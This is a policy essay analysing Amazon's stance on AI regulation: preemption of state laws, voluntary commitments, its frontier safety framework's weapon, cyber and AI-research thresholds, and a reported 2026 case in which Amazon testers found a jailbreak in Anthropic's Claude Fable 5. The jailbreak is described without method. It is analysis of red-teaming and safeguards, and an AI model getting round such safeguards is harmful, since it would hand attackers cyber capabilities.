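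Congress had two proposals to consider by the summer of 2026. The White House offered to support online safety laws, including one on age verification, in exchange for preempting state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*). On 4 June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

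The House draft would be an odd bargain for Amazon, which does not appear to have taken a public position on it. The company would get federal leadership, but through a rule on models rather than on their uses. States would lose their power over model development but could presumably still regulate how businesses use AI in hiring, lending or insurance, so much of the patchwork of state laws would remain. Laws on those uses are the most likely to burden AWS's customers, but they are also the kind of use-based rule that Amazon says it favors.

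The following week, Anthropic, in which Amazon is an investor, told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Amazon has not said publicly what a federal law would have to contain to be an acceptable replacement for the states' laws. That seems to me the largest gap in its position on preemption.

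### Compatible with whose rules?

Amazon makes a similar argument about rules that differ between countries. At a Toronto conference in October 2024, Foster said that "bespoke, unique rules for Canada" would severely limit start-ups that hoped to sell abroad, according to CKOM. She wanted Canadian rules to be "interoperable" with those of other countries. She said the G7 governments all agreed that this was important, but that saying so was different from doing it.

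Amazon would benefit too. Andrew Gamino-Cheong of Trustible, an AI governance company, thought conflicting national requirements were the biggest challenge for a company of Amazon's size. A system that complied with China's rules, for instance, might not be viable in the United States or Europe, he said in PYMNTS's *Amazon’s AI Alignment Call Sparks Industry Debate*.

But wanting compatible rules does not settle which rules to have. A Canadian start-up that sells in Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act whatever Canada does, so a Canadian law that copied the Act might serve it best. Amazon's 2024 article instead proposes Japan, the UK and Australia as partners. The reason must be that Amazon prefers their approach, and it has to justify that preference with the argument for sectoral, use-based rules, because compatibility adds little support.

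### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), help users recognize AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Amazon thus accepted other duties besides watermarking that apply regardless of how customers use a model.

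A year later, Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, published an article that treated the commitments as a success. He described public fears about generative AI as "understandable yet still largely abstract", and said government and industry had responded to them with a consensus. He argued that every company that builds or uses AI must commit to deploying it responsibly, and that it was fair to ask companies to be transparent. He said companies and governments should share information about safety. He also wanted countries to agree on responsible AI measures, to protect American prosperity and security.

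As evidence of progress, Zapolsky cited more than 70 responsible AI features, more than 500 papers and blog posts, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. These figures measure effort, but not whether Amazon's models had become safer or whether the company had kept each promise.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for binding safety laws, replied within days with *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). The group agreed that the world needs shared policies and that companies should help shape them, and it praised Amazon's image watermarks and model documentation. It also asked what a commitment to responsible deployment consists of.

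The group said Amazon's record on product liability, copyright and whistleblowers was not "pristine", but it did not think Amazon was unusually risky. It argued that shareholders of any large company tend to reward executives for returns rather than for keeping informal promises, which makes commitments harder to keep than to announce. It wanted Congress to write minimum safety standards into law, with real financial consequences for companies that fell short.

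The group wrote that Amazon's experts should help design those standards, but that no company should be "the sole judge in its own case". It said independent evaluators should determine whether a company had deployed AI responsibly, and the government should be able to make the company improve its systems if it had not. The Senate Commerce Committee had just approved two bills that the group said would make such evaluations available. The group also wanted a law requiring all large developers of advanced AI to use them, and had drafted a model bill. Neither Senate bill became law in that Congress.

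Amazon does not seem to have answered the group directly, but its other statements are a partial reply. It has never said that voluntary commitments should be the only rules. The 2024 article said of Amazon's responsible AI practices that "regulation should require others to do the same", and Foster wrote in a 2022 post for AWS that high-risk systems should be "subject to appropriate oversight". Amazon has also disclosed more since Zapolsky wrote. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a public report under a G7 code of conduct, explains how the company classifies the risks of its Nova models and tests the models against thresholds. The outside evaluator METR gave feedback on Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which sets those thresholds.

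The best argument for Amazon's position is probably that 2024 was too early for a law requiring independent evaluations, because the methods were still immature. If Congress had required them immediately, companies might have spent years passing tests that measured little. Amazon was helping to pay for better tests through NIST.

This justifies some delay, but the Center for AI Policy had also proposed developing the evaluations before requiring them. Amazon and its critics actually disagree about whether the evaluations should ever be required, and about who decides that a company has failed. Amazon chose its own thresholds, and METR's comments on a policy document are not an independent test of a model. I think the critics have the stronger argument about who should decide.

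Some investors argue that Amazon discloses too little about how its AI is used for them to be sure that its practice matches its commitments. Their shareholder resolution, which IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice center in Seattle, posted in July 2026, includes facial recognition in Ring doorbells among its examples. The resolution is a campaigning document, but an outside audit would be a straightforward way to answer it.

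### "Let the industry figure out what the right standards are"

Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, said in June 2025 that he preferred to leave standards to industry and that the choice "will be driven by our customers", Bloomberg Law reported. The Senate was then considering the ban on state AI rules, but his published remarks do not mention it.

His view is partly compatible with support for NIST. NIST's framework is voluntary, companies help to write it, and customers can demand that a supplier follow it. Schmidt was also talking about how Amazon approaches standards, and may not have meant to exclude the government. But in its letter on the research plan, reported the same month, Amazon asked for strong federal engagement. And in 2019 the company had told NIST that standards should reflect the views of technical experts, specialists from other fields and policymakers, as well as customers.

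Schmidt's background in cybersecurity, where customers are often good enforcers, may explain the difference. A bank that stores its records with AWS will suffer if someone steals them, so it has good reason to demand strong protection and to leave if it doesn't get it. The payment card industry runs its own security standard, which Nicholas Rioux of the software company Labviva suggested to PYMNTS as a model for AI. That standard works partly because card networks can penalize merchants who ignore it.

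With AI, the person harmed is often not the customer. An employer that buys hiring software wants it to be cheap and fast, and may never learn that it rejected good applicants. Those applicants have no contract with the software company and can't switch to a competitor. Customers will press for reliability, security and low cost, but have much less reason to press for fair treatment of third parties. NIST's framework at least includes a step for identifying those people, but only a legal duty would give them a remedy if a company skipped it.

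## What does Amazon say about rules for the most capable models?

Rules based on how a model is used work least well for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank, because the danger begins before any deployer has chosen a use. Only the developer or the company hosting the model can act that early, and Amazon is both. Since 2023, Amazon has become much more specific about what it would do itself, but only slightly more specific about what the law should require.

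### The UK's question in 2023

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked several leading companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One area covered when a company would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model, and when the company would disclose the risk to governments.

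Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named no such condition. It called measuring what frontier models can do "an evolving science" and described how AWS assessed Titan, its model family at the time. AWS studied likely uses, worked out who might attack or misuse the models, and had testers try to make them misbehave. AWS then asked whether a malicious person could do more harm with Titan than with the internet alone, and concluded that Titan added no safety risk.

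In making that comparison, Amazon was already considering what a model can do for an attacker, which a purely use-based rule would miss. But it did not say how much added risk would be too much. It said researchers had yet to work out how to define a capability, how capability relates to risk, and how to prove that a limit on a model will hold. These were fair questions, and a company whose models were no more dangerous than a search engine had little need for a stopping point that year. But the government had asked about "increasingly capable" systems, and Amazon did not say in its reply what it would do if a dangerous model arrived before researchers had answered these questions.

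### The 2025 framework

Amazon gave a fuller answer in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It had endorsed a set of international safety commitments at the Seoul summit the year before. In the framework, Amazon set a threshold in each of three areas:

- **Weapons:** the model could give a non-expert enough interactive help to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
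- **Cyberattacks:** the model could help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the help has to go materially beyond what other tools and public research offer.

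Amazon tests a model during training and again before release to find the most it can do. It uses automated benchmarks, expert testers and "uplift studies", which are controlled trials that compare a group attempting a task with the model to a group attempting it without, to measure how much the model helps.

If such a trial showed that a new model had crossed the cyber threshold, the testing team would report this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The developers would add safeguards, such as removing dangerous training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and answers, and protecting the weights from theft. The team would then test the safeguards, and senior leaders would review the results and decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards failed, Amazon says it would not release the model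 until it had better ones.

This answers the British question about deployment, but not the one about development. The framework doesn't specify a test result at which Amazon would stop training a model, and its promise covers only public release, so the company could keep using a dangerous model internally. The AI research threshold is also very high, since a model that did nine-tenths of the work of frontier research would not "fully" automate it. Only Amazon employees take part in the release decision.

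The framework is broadly typical of the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. In 2024, METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied.

Amazon appears to use its framework. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, who work on responsible AI at Amazon, reported an evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite in all three areas. Amazon had earlier reported on Nova Premier. It promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, but no revised version seems to be public.

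A larger limitation is that the framework covers only models that Amazon develops. AWS scheduled Nova Premier for retirement on 14 September 2026, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. Six days before that date, AWS made OpenAI's most capable model to date generally available, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The most dangerous model Amazon offers is therefore likely to be one that its thresholds do not cover.

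### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon was worried about a model made by another company, Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model, on 9 June, and AWS offered it on Bedrock the same day. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, and it gave Fable safeguards meant to block that skill.

Amazon's researchers soon found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, that gave access to information usable in a cyberattack, and they told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was concerned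 about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials.

The next day, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline, and AWS removed them from Bedrock at Anthropic's request. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

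It is unclear whether Jassy wanted or expected this result. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. But the reported concern he took to the government was about what the models could do, regardless of who used them. That differs from Foster's emphasis in 2024 on risks in how people deploy AI.

The episode is also a good reason to write rules in advance. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline when there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model is taken off the market.

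When Fable was about to return, Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models. She argued that attackers should not gain significant new capabilities before companies, governments and universities have had a chance to protect themselves. Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic strengthen Fable's safeguards, and requests that triggered them would now go to an older model. Herzog welcomed Anthropic's published system for ranking the severity of flaws in safeguards and responding to them, and hoped the industry would refine it, but she did not propose a law.

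AWS has also changed the terms on which it sells these models. In 2023, Amazon told the British government that Bedrock did not store prompts or outputs, and that its screening for abuse was automated, with no human review. For Claude Fable 5.1, a later version, AWS requires customers to let it keep prompts and outputs for human safety review, with an exemption for some eligible customers. The requirement covers a law firm summarizing contracts as well as a security company, so it is in effect a model-level rule that AWS imposes by contract.

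### "Ready and safe to use"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow AI development. 李 (2026) writes in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. The heads of Nvidia and Meta said companies should assess and control the risks themselves, and President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a hoax.

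Amazon first commented publicly on 17 September. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," a spokesperson told Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's version of the report. The spokesperson said companies should release models when they are "ready and safe to use", which takes rigorous testing and strong safeguards. There were risks, the spokesperson added, "if that doesn't happen collectively". Amazon also expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections. Bloomberg received much the same statement by email from spokesperson Tom Parnell, according to IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026).

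Accounts of Amazon's stance on a slowdown differ slightly. The English report says the company "stopped short" of calling for one, while the summary of Reuters' *Amazon se suma al debate sobre seguridad de IA* (2026), published in Colombia, says it distanced itself from the idea. The English wording seems closer to the spokesperson's statement, which neither endorsed a slowdown nor argued against one.

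In practice, Amazon's position could still lead to a slowdown. If proper testing of a very capable model takes six months, its release will be six months later. But Amazon's condition applies at release, so a company that passes its tests quickly need not slow down. The condition doesn't address risks that arise earlier, such as the theft of a model still in training. It also doesn't specify who decides that a model is ready, and presumably each company would decide for its own models.

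The word "collectively" matters because, if the danger is that some companies will test carefully while others rush, one company's promise can't remove it. This is the usual argument for a legal duty, which would also bind companies that would not have volunteered. Amazon comes close to making that argument but does not conclude that a legal duty is needed. "Protections" worked out with government could mean a statute, a NIST standard or another round of voluntary commitments.

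*'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that in November Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. This fits Amazon's preference for safeguards built in before release, and it resembles Kellogg's argument against data center moratoriums. Garman's point is reasonable, because stopping a model after an attack does not undo the attack. But in June, Amazon's testers found a flaw in a model that was already on sale, and withdrawing the model was the quickest way to contain it. Garman's statement does not rule out having a brake, but Amazon has not explained what a good one would look like.

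### What the law already requires

Some of this is now mandatory in the European Union. The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. All providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act as adopted presumes systemic risk based on the model itself, when training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

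The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. The Commission could start enforcing them a year later, with powers to request information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A code of practice sets out one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few that make the most advanced models. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

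Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that Amazon was among the first 26 companies to sign the code of practice on AI models. Weeks earlier, CCIA Europe, a trade group that represents Amazon and other large technology companies, had complained that the code's requirements were still "disproportionate", according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Amazon may not have shared this view.

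The signature is also weak evidence of support, because Amazon would have had the same underlying duties if it had refused. Signing was the easier way to obey a law it had not asked for. Still, it does suggest that Amazon considers such duties workable. In Canada eighteen months earlier, Foster had wanted the law to separate high-risk from low-risk contexts even for general-purpose systems. The EU's duties don't make that distinction, and Amazon agreed to a detailed set of practices for meeting them.

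The United States has less law of this kind. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Proposals in Congress in 2026 included the FRONTIER Act and the House draft on preemption. Neither Amazon's September statement, as reported, nor Herzog's post takes a position on any of these measures or says what should happen to a developer that skips its tests.

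Amazon clearly accepts testing as a norm, but it is harder to establish whether it wants testing to be a legal duty. The strongest evidence that it does is the line in its 2024 article about requiring others to adopt its responsible AI practices, which include pre-release testing. A law that made every frontier developer test its models and publish the results would therefore add little to what Amazon already promises. I suspect its real reservations are about penalties and outside judges, but it has not said so.

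### What a slower pace would cost Amazon

Amazon has money at stake in this question in several ways. According to 李's report, by April 2026 it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and had agreed to add up to $20 billion if Anthropic met certain commercial targets. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. If these companies slowed down, AWS would probably sell less computing for a time, and Bedrock would have fewer new models to offer. Herzog wrote that customers regularly ask to get the latest models as quickly as possible.

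Observers do not usually count Amazon's models as direct competitors to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IT之家. Strict rules for only the most capable models might therefore fall mainly on other companies, and could even help Amazon catch up as a developer. As a cloud provider, Amazon also has a strong interest in keeping powerful hacking tools away from criminals, who would use them against its customers.

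These interests conflict, so they cannot explain Amazon's position by themselves, and even if they could, that would not show the position was wrong. A condition on release suits a company that sells computing better than a general slowdown would, but Microsoft sells computing too, and its chief executive supported Amodei. In June, Amazon reported a flaw in the leading product of a company in which it had invested billions, and the product was off the market within two days. Some employees joked that Amazon had "snitched", an engineer told Herrera and Nolan.
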